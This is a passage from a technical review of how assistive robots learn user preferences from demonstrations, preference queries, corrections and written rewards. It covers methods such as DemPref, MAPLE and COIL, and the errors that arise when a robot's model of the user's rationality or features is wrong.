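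However, all three systems tended to err in the same direction, by giving too much credit. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into the bowl, which it had been told to avoid, and all three scores kept rising. In another, the GVL and ReWiND scores rose while nuts spilled beside the plate. Asking the same model for more answers would only repeat such a mistake.

Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of bad examples. Language models can learn from plenty of bad text, which takes almost no effort to produce, but a bad robot demonstration takes time and can break things. Researchers also usually delete failures because they want robots to copy successes. Shuffled videos are a poor substitute because a real robot reacts to its mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore call on researchers to publish their failures, including dangerous ones, and to build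 better simulations of them.

The paper supports the argument with an experiment that gave GVL examples of failures before it scored new attempts. Videos of real failures improved its agreement with people more than written descriptions alone did, and they reduced serious cases of undeserved credit. This shows that examples of failure can help, but not that a lack of them is the main cause of the errors. The descriptions also came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so GVL may have benefited from learning what those evaluators looked for.

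A broader test by Liang and colleagues covered 27 systems and 1,117 videos of real robots. The best systems ranked complete attempts well enough to separate good ones from bad ones. Their scores during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. For example, a system may fail to lower the score when a robot puts a cup in the right place and then knocks it off. None of the systems indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

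Part of the problem had gone unnoticed because a common test of these models checks whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores. A model that scored frames only by elapsed time would pass. Errors also matter more when a robot trains on the scores than when it uses them to pick the best of a few attempts, since training rewards any behaviour that the model overrates. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

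### Task success and personal taste

Better training data would help a model recognise a spill, but wouldn't help it predict whether a particular user minds coffee passing over a laptop. Paths A and B both deliver the coffee intact, so a model that judged success perfectly would give them the same score. Evaluators' opinions also partly reflect their own tastes, so a model that agreed with all of them would have learned what evaluators like, which may differ from what the user likes.

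A model that answers for the user can therefore mislead the robot badly. Suppose the user is careful but most people are hurried, so the model always chooses path A. If the robot treats ten of these answers as the user's own, the probability it assigns to "careful" falls from 0.50 to less than one in ten million, even though the answers only repeat one guess about people in general.

It is safer to use that guess only as a starting point. If the robot begins with a belief of 0.30 that the user is "careful", it will take path A until the user answers a question. One answer favouring path B raises the belief to 0.58, and the robot switches to the detour. Starting from the model's guess lets the robot ask fewer questions of users who fit it and does little harm to the others.

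A model could also check whether the robot has followed a preference the user has stated, such as staying away from the laptop. But the model can miss even an explicit instruction, as the lid and the bowl show, and it can check only the preferences the user thought to mention.

In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), the user answers the questions, and a language model helps find ones that are informative and easy to answer. The system keeps a belief over possible preferences and updates it using the user's comments in ordinary language and rankings of trajectories. If the careful user mentioned being worried about electronics, such a system could immediately ask for a comparison of routes near the laptop.

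Mahmud and colleagues report that MAPLE learned faster and made it easier for people to answer correctly on two benchmarks, including one that involved planning vehicle routes on real maps. Routes are easy to describe in words, since people talk about tolls and motorways. It may be harder for a language model to tell whether a user would find two arm movements easy to compare.

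## Which kind of input should a robot ask for, and when?

If the user can steer the arm well enough, the robot should usually ask for one demonstration first and then use preference queries to settle what is still unclear. Most of the evidence for this order comes from simulated users. For a user who can't move the arm, the robot needs to start with a different kind of input.

### One demonstration and 15 queries

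Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations to form a rough belief and queries to refine it. In the version by Bıyık and colleagues, the belief after the demonstrations is

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D · w · (sum of the demonstrations' features)) · P(w)

where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Each answer then updates this belief by Bayes' rule. In most of their experiments, β_D was 0.02, compared with 1 for answers, so the robot treated demonstrations as much less reliable.

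In a study of DemPref, 15 people taught a Fetch robot arm in two ways. They taught one robot by giving five demonstrations with a keyboard, and the other, which used DemPref, by giving one demonstration and answering 15 queries. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach both robots about equally well. Participants then watched each robot do the task in a different scene from the one used for teaching. They significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and would rather use DemPref again.

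However, they did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297). DemPref required one demonstration instead of five, but it took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or over 11 minutes for all 15. One participant also found it hard to tell what the queries were about. The system chose queries by volume removal, which tends to produce pairs that are hard to tell apart. Choosing them by information gain might have made teaching easier.

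The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes did not reach for its goal at all, because it gave too much weight to avoiding a block. A simplified example shows why this mistake stayed hidden during teaching. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points and the user's true penalty is 1 point per unit of closeness to the block, but the robot has learned a penalty of 3.

| Scene | Closeness to the block | Reward for reaching, true penalty | Reward for reaching, learned penalty |
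|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Test | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Staying still earns 0, so with the learned penalty the robot reaches for the goal in the first scene but not in the second. Five similar demonstrations in the first scene fit both penalties. The robot could instead ask the user to choose between passing close to the block and not reaching the goal, and the answer would expose the mistake.

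Bıyık and colleagues suggest that queries may make a robot less sensitive to badly chosen features and teaching scenes that vary little, but they did not test this rigorously. Demonstrations in several scenes might have helped as well. The study also had no robot that learned from queries alone, so it can't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

### How many queries is a demonstration worth?

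Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many queries one demonstration can replace. The simulated users gave zero, one or three demonstrations before answering queries. The researchers then counted how many queries a robot without a demonstration needed to learn the weights as well as a robot that had received one demonstration and 10 answers.

| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration | Queries saved by one demonstration |
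|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 25 |
| Reaching with an arm | 20 | 10 |

At 45 seconds per query, the saving is 7.5 to 19 minutes of waiting. A user who finds the arm tiring might still prefer attempting one demonstration to waiting that long. But a program generated these demonstrations using the true weights, so a novice's demonstration could be less useful.

Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task and during the first 10 queries of the driving task. In the reaching task, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers say this is because good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones make the robot confident about the wrong weights.

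The coffee example shows how this slows learning. Suppose a careful user can't get the arm around the laptop and demonstrates path A instead. One such demonstration lowers the robot's belief in "careful" from 0.50 to 0.15. If the user then picks B over A when the robot asks, the belief rises to 0.37, which is enough for the robot to take the detour. After three demonstrations of path A, the belief is below 0.01, and the user has to pick B four times before the robot takes the detour.

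*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* also reports that a robot learned more from a demonstration followed by queries than from the demonstration alone. But in its tests with 500 simulated users, DemPref got worse with further answers when the robot lacked one of the three features that mattered, because the robot attributed every answer to the two features it had. Further queries therefore can't make up for a feature that the robot does not measure.

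### Do demonstrations have to come first?

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that asking for demonstrations first gives the robot at least as much information as asking for them after the queries. Their proof compares two totals:

I(demonstrations) + I(answers to queries chosen afterwards) ≥ I(demonstrations) + I(answers to queries chosen beforehand)

I is information about the weights. The first term is the same on both sides because the proof assumes that a demonstration reveals the same amount whenever the user gives it. The second term on each side is only the information that the answers add to the demonstrations, so the theorem depends on whether queries chosen after the demonstrations are at least as informative as those chosen before.

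This is clearly true for a single query, because the robot picks the most informative query given the demonstrations, and any query it might have chosen earlier is still available. But a robot that asks several queries usually chooses them *greedily*, maximising the information from the next answer without considering later ones, and the best first query may not be part of the best pair.

A small counterexample shows how the inequality can fail. Suppose the coffee has to pass a laptop and a vase, and the user may or may not want the robot to avoid each of them. That makes four equally likely types of user, all of whom answer queries without error. The robot can ask whether the user prefers the direct path to

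- a slightly longer path around the laptop,
- a slightly longer path around the vase, or
- a much longer path around both, which only someone who cares about both would choose.

Without a demonstration, the laptop query and the vase query each give 1 bit of information, and the query about both gives 0.81 bits. A greedy robot asks the first two, and the answers identify the user's type.

Suppose the user first gives a demonstration that goes around both objects, which raises the probability that they care about each one from 0.5 to 0.7. The probability that they care about both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The query about both objects now yields 1.00 bits, and each of the two simple queries, about one object, yields only 0.88, so the robot asks about both. If the user rejects the long path, three types of user remain possible, and one more query can't always separate them. On average, the robot gains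 1.50 bits from its two queries, whereas the two simple ones would have yielded all 1.76 remaining bits. No other demonstration can make up for this loss, because the two simple queries already reveal which objects the user cares about.

If the robot planned both queries together, asking for the demonstration first could not hurt, since the robot could always choose the same queries as before. But planning a long series of queries is intractable, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that choosing queries greedily by information gain has no general performance guarantee.

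Asking for a demonstration before the queries is still a sensible rule of thumb. In 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, robots learned consistently better when they received the demonstration first than when they received it afterwards, though the differences were small. The assumption that a demonstration reveals the same amount whenever it is given may matter more with real people. Someone who has just compared several paths may have realised what they care about and demonstrate it more clearly, or may be too tired to demonstrate well.

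### Correcting the belief before asking

Even in the right order, a demonstration can mislead the robot about anything the user neglected while steering, which is why Merker and colleagues (October 2026) correct the belief before the first query. They approximate it with a bell-shaped distribution. If correlations between weights are left out, it has the form

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − μᵢ)²)

where μᵢ is the weight the robot expects for a feature and λᵢ is how sure it is. The correction depends on how well the demonstrations conveyed the feature.

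| Feature | Expected weight μ | Certainty λ |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Taken from the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so every weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant to the task | 0 | Higher the more sure a language model is that it is irrelevant |

The researchers find irrelevant features by asking a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider a feature necessary for the task. They take the majority answer and use the share of votes as the measure of certainty.

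The method was tested in two simulated scenes with 20 different combinations of neglected features. On average, rewards learned with the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than those learned with standard information gain after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The bell-shaped approximation by itself made learning slightly worse, so the improvement came from the correction.

In the simulations, telling the user which feature was underspecified helped at first. But when the user had neglected only one feature, the learned reward later got worse, because answers about the laptop alone can't show how to weigh it against the other features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot learns, but have not yet tested how to do this.

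Twelve people with an average age of 23.8 then tried four versions of the system, with and without the corrected belief and with and without explanations. Each answered 80 queries in total. The demonstrations came from a simulated user who neglected either the laptop or a person nearby. Participants compared the paths on a screen because some would have been unsafe on a real arm.

The correction and the explanations improved the learned reward by similar amounts. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer, made their purpose clearer, and lowered participants' workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. The correction had no effect on workload. Participants did not significantly prefer any version. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others felt constrained because they wanted to balance the features themselves.

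The researchers also compared the workload with that of 12 people from their earlier study, who had guided an arm by hand after the robot named a neglected feature. All scores are out of 100.

| NASA-TLX score | Queries with explanations | Demonstrations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in overall workload. The comparison also left out the queries without explanations, whose workload of about 25 was no lower than that of the demonstrations. Queries are less tiring for someone with weak arms, but if a person's main difficulty is attention or memory, a good explanation may matter more than switching from demonstrations to queries.

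In a further test without participants, a real arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected the cat, a robot using standard information gain still carried the knife closer to the cat after ten queries than a robot with the corrected belief did.

### Treating every input as a choice

To choose between a demonstration and a query, the robot has to measure both on the same scale. Jeon and colleagues do this by treating every input as a *reward-rational choice*, a choice that follows the Boltzmann-rational model. Some inputs, such as a push or an instruction, aren't trajectories and have no reward of their own, so the robot links each option to the behaviour it stands for, which they call *grounding*.

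| Input | What the user could have chosen | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any trajectory | That trajectory |
| Preference query | The trajectories shown | The one the user picked |
| Written reward | Any reward the author might have written | What the robot does with it in the scenes the author wrote it for |
| Correction | Any push | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
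| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Spoken instruction | Any instruction the robot understands | Any trajectory that follows it |

If the inputs depend only on the user's reward and not on each other, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A written reward produced good motion in two scenes, but many of the remaining candidates would have taken the arm too close to the person or the table in two others. After they added an improved version of one trajectory and the answer to one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right motion in all four scenes. They chose the true weights and gave all the inputs themselves, without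 errors, so a real user would probably need to give more input.

The same model lets the robot estimate which input would be most informative. In the coffee example, with β = 1 for both, a demonstration yields 0.22 bits and a query about paths A and B yields 0.30. The query yields more here because the robot has only one thing to learn. If the coffee instead passed four such objects, and the robot had to learn separately how careful the user is about each, one demonstration past all four would yield 0.89 bits, while a query about one of them would still yield 0.30.

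Jeon and colleagues found the same shift in simulations of a robot crossing a grid of coloured squares. They let the program choose between demonstrations and comparisons ten times for each of 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Using both led to lower regret in new grids than using demonstrations alone, and regret fell faster than with comparisons alone. The simulated users made no mistakes.

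Comparisons become more useful later because a demonstration normally shows only the user's favourite path. In the original coffee scene, two users with exposure weights of −1.1 and −3 would both demonstrate path B, so the robot can't tell them apart from demonstrations if they make no mistakes. But it can ask them to choose between path A and a detour of 3 units, even though both users like path B better than either. The first user prefers path A (−2.1 against −3) and the second prefers the detour (−3 against −4).

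When users can choose between several inputs, the robot may also learn from which one they choose. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches the robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. This inference could be wrong at home, where an older user may switch the robot off because they are not strong enough to push the arm.

### Choosing an input by information and cost

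A robot that chooses inputs only by how informative they are ignores the effort they require. *INQUIRE* (2022), by Fitzgerald and colleagues, presents a method that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, preference queries and binary ratings. According to *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, the method picks the input expected to be most informative and can account for the effort each requires.

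Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also consider whether the user is likely to respond. Their robot already has a reward for its main task but has to learn a penalty for side effects, such as breaking a vase. It can ask for seven kinds of feedback, including approval, corrections, demonstrations and even a recording of where the user looks. The method, called *adaptive feedback selection*, first groups similar situations and asks more often about the groups where the robot has been most wrong. It then picks the kind of feedback with the highest score:

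score = ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n)

ψ (psi) is the probability that the user responds, and C is the cost of that kind of feedback. The number of rounds so far is t, and n is how often the robot has received this kind of feedback. The second term encourages the robot to try kinds it has rarely used. Suppose a user gives a demonstration 30% of the time at a cost of 5, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down 90% of the time at a cost of 1. If V is the same for both, the first term is 15 times as high for the thumbs.

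The meaning of V is less clear. Anand and Saisubramanian call it information gain and intend the robot to maximise it, but the formula divides by it, so a higher V lowers the score. The formula makes more sense if V measures the remaining mismatch between the feedback and what the robot has learned from it, which is close to how they calculate it.

In four simulated tasks, the method avoided side effects about as well as other ways of choosing feedback, or better. Avoiding them took extra effort, though. In one task where the robot couldn't avoid all side effects, finishing took an average of 63 units of effort, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties.

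The best order of inputs also differed between tasks. When the robot had to push a box, it learned faster if demonstrations came before corrections, but when it had to get past vases, corrections worked better first. This is a reason not to extend the rule from Bıyık and colleagues to every pair of inputs, since their theorem concerns only demonstrations and preference queries. The simulated users always gave accurate feedback, and the robot knew the costs and response probabilities in advance. With a new user, it would have to learn these too.

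A robot that will stay with someone for years also has to consider future tasks. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* describes COIL, a planner that chooses between three requests. The robot can ask the user to teach it a skill, state a preference or do the task themselves. COIL treats this like deciding where to open warehouses:

total cost = cost of opening the warehouses + cost of serving each customer from the cheapest one

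Teaching the robot a skill can help with many later tasks, while taking over a task helps only with that one. Suppose teaching takes 12 units of the user's effort, doing the task by hand takes 5, and each time the robot does it takes 1. For three similar tasks, both plans take 15 units. For four, teaching takes 16 and doing them by hand takes 20, so the robot should ask to be taught.

COIL asks about a preference if the cost of asking plus the average cost of the plan afterwards is no more than the cost of the current plan. Suppose the current plan costs 20, and two equally likely answers would lead to plans that cost 12 and 18. The average is 15, so COIL asks if the question costs 5 or less.

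The planner also learns from failed lessons. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it estimates a 50% chance that teaching will work. After two real failures, the estimate falls to 25%, and the planner becomes more likely to hand the task to the user. This could spare a novice many useless attempts. But someone who bought the robot because they can no longer do the task can't take over, so the robot would need to ask a carer instead.

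COIL's interactions cost 12–20% less than those of the best competing method in simulation and 23% less in a physical test with a conveyor belt. These savings depend on the cost assigned to each request. A designer adapting such a planner for home use would have to find out how much effort a lesson or a question takes for that user.

### Demonstrations, written rewards and queries compared

The table compares the three main inputs using results from several studies. "No evidence" means that none of these studies measured it.

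| | Demonstrations | Written rewards | Preference queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: physical demand, out of 100 | 31.7 for guiding an arm | No evidence | 3.8 with explanations |
| Cost: overall workload, out of 100 | 24.2 | No comparable figure | 17.4 with explanations, about 25 without |
| Cost: time | 17–24 seconds per demonstration by hand | Up to an hour to choose four numbers | About 45 seconds of waiting per query in one system |
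| Typical error | The robot mistakes slips, habits or neglect for wishes | The author omits a feature or picks weights that suit only the tested scene | The user overlooks a feature or judges differently from how the robot assumes |
| Reliability in a new scene | Some arms never reached for the goal | 14 of 30 rewards worked when food and water were far apart | No evidence for queries alone |
| Reliability with older teachers | Eight of 11 had trouble remembering the steps | No evidence | No evidence |

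The table can't show which input is most accurate. Its only direct comparison is between the workloads of demonstrations and queries, and it used two separate groups. The other figures come from different people, robots and tasks. For example, experts in reinforcement learning wrote the rewards, while most of the people who gave demonstrations by hand had little experience with that way of teaching.

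A fair test would have the same people use all three inputs to convey a preference of their own, then judge the robot in a new scene. The within-person comparison by Bıyık and colleagues came close but did not include written rewards. The robot-arm example by Jeon and colleagues included a written reward but no participants.

For a user who can't move the arm, the robot could start with queries, though it may need 10 to 25 more of them. A carer's demonstration could reduce that number, provided the robot gives it a low β, since the carer may want something different. A reward written by the manufacturer could also be the starting point if the robot treats it as evidence and lets the user's answers overrule it.

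## What happens when the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong?

A robot with a wrong model of the person can become more certain of the wrong reward as it receives more input. It may overestimate how reliably the person picks the better option, lack a feature the person cares about, or treat an action based on a false belief as evidence of what the person wants. Such errors can affect demonstrations, answers, corrections and written rewards, because the robot needs a model of the person to interpret any of them.

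### Trusting the user's choices too much

Suppose again that the hurried user's hand slips during a demonstration and the arm takes path B around the laptop. How much this misleads the robot depends on the rationality coefficient β it assumes.

| Assumed β | Chance of path B, hurried user | Chance of path B, careful user | Belief in "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
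| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At β = 5, the robot treats such a slip as almost impossible, so it becomes 99% sure that the user is careful. Under the stopping rule in the earlier example, the robot asks about paths A and B only if the question would yield at least 0.16 bits. After the slip, the question would yield 0.22 bits at β = 1, so the robot would ask it. At β = 5, it would yield only about 0.05 bits, so the robot would take the detour on every trip without asking.

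Assuming too low a β mainly wastes the user's time. At β = 1, the robot takes path A after a hurried user demonstrates it once. At β = 0.1, the user has to demonstrate it five times.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain this asymmetry. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot's model gives to that mistake under the person's true reward is at most

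exp(−β × reward lost through the mistake)

The hurried user's mistake loses 1 point, so the limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. With a high β, each mistake counts heavily against the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their behavior whatever β the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

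More demonstrations help if the slips are random. Even at β = 5, one later demonstration of path A would lower the belief in "careful" from 0.99 to 0.01. But the robot has to receive that demonstration, and it won't request one if it is already sure.

### Measuring how reliable a user is

The robot can estimate β by asking for input on a task whose reward it already knows. Suppose it asks someone to act as the careful user, and in ten demonstrations the person takes path B seven times, path C twice and path A once. The value of β that makes these choices most likely is about 1.1. If the person had taken path B all ten times, the best-fitting β would be infinite, so the robot should set an upper limit on β in advance.

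Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate rationality level, β, for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, because some kinds of input are harder to give than others. In simulated grids of coloured squares, fitting β to 20 pieces of input on known rewards was enough for the robot to learn new rewards almost as well as if it had known the true β. When the simulated users made many mistakes, it did much better than a robot that always assumed β = 1.

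Seven people aged 21 to 58 then took part in a user study. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, while comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Seven people are too few to show how much β varies between users.

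The results also qualify the advice to begin with a demonstration. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low, even if β was the same for both. Someone who makes many mistakes and can choose any route will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison limits the choice to two routes that the robot has selected because the answer would be useful.

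A home user may find this kind of calibration odd, because they have to pursue a goal that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how best to estimate β in practice. Park and Collins avoid calibration by estimating β and the reward from the same answers. But the answers depend only on the product of the two, so the robot also needs an assumption about the typical size of each. Their users were simulated. A β that fits a real user in the morning may be too high in the evening, when the user is tired.

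### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human behavior will describe a real person perfectly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward when actions vary continuously, as a robot arm's movements do. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the robot learns.

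Hong and colleagues consider this constructed person unlikely in practice, though. The person's behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording. For example, they might be far more likely to guide the arm through one particular point than through another a millimetre away, and only if they have one particular reward.

For more ordinary behaviour, they prove a reassuring limit:

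average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D

θ* is the true list of reward weights and θ̃ is the list the robot learns. D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If a hurried user has a β of 1, D is 0.07 when the robot assumes 2 and 0.76 when it assumes 5. For the same c, the limit on the error is about 11 times as high when the robot assumes 5 as when it assumes 2.

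The number c describes how sharply choices respond to changes in the reward. The proof requires that once an option becomes less likely as a weight grows, it never becomes more likely as the weight grows further. In the coffee example, this means that someone who cares more and more about the laptop would not give up path A and later return to it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this plausible condition fails.

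The researchers also tested the idea with recordings of ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed near-perfect piloting would misjudge where these people had wanted to land. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these people, the error in the learned reward fell steadily.

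This is encouraging evidence for improving models of people, but the robot had to learn only one number, the position of the landing pad, which made the task easier. The limit also applies to the weights, not to regret. In a new scene, a small error in the weights can cause a large loss for the user, and Hong and colleagues point out that this loss can't be limited in general without knowing the scene.

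### Blaming the wrong feature

A missing feature can cause an error that further answers reinforce. Suppose a cat sleeps beside path A, and the robot has no feature for closeness to the cat. The hurried user loses 3 extra points on path A, 1.5 on path C and none on path B.

| Path | Hurried user's true reward with the cat there | Careful user's reward in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −4 |
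| B | −4 | −2 |
| C | −5 | −3 |

The rewards in the two columns differ by 2 points on every path, so both users would make each choice with the same probability. After three answers for path B, the robot's belief in "careful" rises from 0.50 to 0.97, and more answers would usually raise it further. If the cat then moves next to path B, the robot will carry the coffee past it, and the hurried user will lose 4 points compared with path A.

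This is why DemPref got worse over ten answers in Mehta and Losey's tests with 500 simulated users, reported in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They removed three features in turn: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table.

Corrections can mislead a robot in the same way. In another test, Mehta and Losey gave a method called Coactive only one feature, the distance to the goal, although the simulated user also cared about the laptop or the angle of the cup. Coactive therefore treated every push as information about the goal.

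In simulations with ten possible outcomes, Park and Collins found that leaving out outcomes that matter sharply increased the error in predicted preferences, while including ones that don't matter increased it only modestly. They recommend including features that are reasonably likely to matter, but not every available measurement, because each extra feature slows learning somewhat.

### Learning without a fixed list of features

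Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list by training a neural network to score each state of the robot directly. The state includes the positions of the arm's joints and of objects in the scene. The method assumes that whatever the user does is better than small variations on it:

1. After a demonstration, a program makes smoothly distorted copies of the trajectory. The network learns to score the original above the copies.
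2. After a correction, the network learns to score the corrected section above the robot's original motion and above distorted copies of the correction.
3. After a preference query, the network learns only to rank the trajectories as the user did, since the preferred one may still be poor.

For each of these pairs, training raises the Boltzmann-rational model's probability of choosing the better trajectory, with the network's total score as the reward. The robot trains three such networks. If they rank two trajectories differently, it can ask the user to compare them. It then calculates its new path directly, so it doesn't have to practise by trial and error near a person.

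Fifteen people with an average age of 25 tried the method on a real arm. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep away from the user, and five to scoop and pour. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The method had lower regret than all three competing methods in the task of keeping away from the user, and lower regret than two of them in the other tasks. Participants thought the method learned best, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach. Teaching and learning took about 10 minutes, compared with over 15 for two of the competing methods.

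The more flexible network learned less well than DemPref when DemPref had all three relevant features, so designers who know which features matter should supply them. The network also can't learn to avoid a cat whose position the robot doesn't measure. And if a user can't reach across the table, all their demonstrations will stop short, so the assumption that demonstrations are better than nearby alternatives will be wrong every time. Mehta and Losey acknowledge this problem, and add that their method can't guarantee safe motion unless a designer sets limits, for example on speed.

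### Noticing input that no known feature explains

A robot that keeps its list of features can still check whether they explain what the user does by estimating β from the input instead of fixing it. The estimate is high if some set of weights explains the input well and low if none does. When it is low, the robot changes its belief very little. Merker and colleagues credit this approach to Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, who developed it for demonstrations and physical corrections in papers from 2018 and 2020.

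Suppose the user demonstrates a new path D, with a length of 2.5 and an exposure of 1. It goes over the laptop and is longer than path B, so neither the careful nor the hurried user would want it. The table compares robots that assume a fixed β with one that initially treats β = 0, 1 and 5 as equally likely.

| Demonstrated path | Belief in "careful", β fixed at 5 | Belief in "careful", β fixed at 1 | Belief in "careful", β estimated | Probability that β is 0 |
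|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

After path D, the robot that assumes β = 5 becomes 92% sure that the user is hurried, although the path suits neither user. The robot that estimates β leaves its belief about the user almost unchanged and assigns a 92% probability to β = 0, which would mean that its features don't help predict the user's choice. The user may have moved the arm carelessly, or may care about something the robot doesn't measure. One demonstration isn't enough to tell which, but if the user repeats path D, a missing feature becomes the better explanation.

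When a user corrects the robot, Bobu and colleagues compare the user's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone pushes hard but hardly changes those features, they are probably trying to change something the robot has no feature for.

The check can't detect the sleeping cat in the original scene, because the laptop explains the user's choices. Removing the laptop would expose the problem, because path B would then be longer than path A without avoiding anything the robot knows about. If the hurried user still took path B three times, those choices would be more than six times as likely under random choice as under the careful user's weights. Varying the scene can therefore help the robot detect errors it would otherwise miss.

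A robot that suspects it is missing a feature can ask the user to teach it that feature. FERL, a later method by Bobu and colleagues, asks for short movements that show how the feature changes, such as starting close to the cat and moving away. Mehta and Losey allowed FERL ten of these movements for each missing feature, on top of the 20 inputs in the test, but their own network still had lower regret when a feature was missing. Ten extra movements would also be a lot to ask of someone who finds the arm heavy.

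The October 2026 method by Merker and colleagues, which directs questions at neglected features, doesn't solve this problem. Its questions can only cover features on its initial list, and it doesn't revise its diagnosis as the answers arrive. Someone still has to draw up the list, although a language model can suggest entries from a description of the task.

### Telling a wish from a mistake

Even a complete list of features doesn't show why a person acts as they do. In the earlier spill example, the short route carried a 5% risk of a spill, and the detour had a 1-point larger penalty. Suppose the robot knows this risk, and two users always take the detour.

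| | Risk the user believes in | Points lost in a spill | Loss the user expects on the short route | True average loss on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who overestimates the risk | 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| User who dreads spills | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose one user overestimates the risk of a spill on the short route, while another knows the true risk but strongly dislikes spills. Both expect to lose 2 points on that route, so they both take the detour. The robot should take the short route for the first user and the detour for the second. But if it assumes everyone knows the true risk, more demonstrations of the detour will only make it more certain that both users strongly dislike spills.

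Armstrong and Mindermann generalised this argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a *planner*, which is the way a person turns the reward into actions. Someone who always takes path B in the coffee example could be

- a careful user with weights (−1, −3) who picks the best path,
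- a user with the opposite weights, (1, 3), who always picks the worst path, or
- a user with no preference who takes path B out of habit.

The opposite weights give path A 4 points, path C 3 and path B 2, so B is the worst path. In the Boltzmann-rational model, reversing the signs of both β and the weights does not change the predicted choices in any scene, so even unlimited observations in every possible scene could not separate the two rewards. By contrast, when the model of the person is correct, varied scenes can often separate rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

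Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can lead a robot to the wrong one. Assuming that the person always picks the worst option is about as simple as assuming that the person always picks the best. A realistic account, with complicated wishes and complicated mistakes, would be longer than either. They conclude that the robot needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from behaviour.

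### What can replace certainty about people?

If we assume only that people choose better than at random, β must be positive. This rules out the most absurd explanations, such as a user who always wants the opposite of what they choose. The assumption is hard to dispute in ordinary household tasks, but it isn't enough to distinguish between the two users who fear a spill.

Knowing the type of mistake would help more. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares rewards learned using a correct model of a simulated person's biases with those learned using the Boltzmann-rational model at β = 10. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than any differences caused by the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The robot wrongly concludes that the nearby reward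 is worth almost as much. Hong and colleagues say the paper also shows that a robot that knows the type of bias can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

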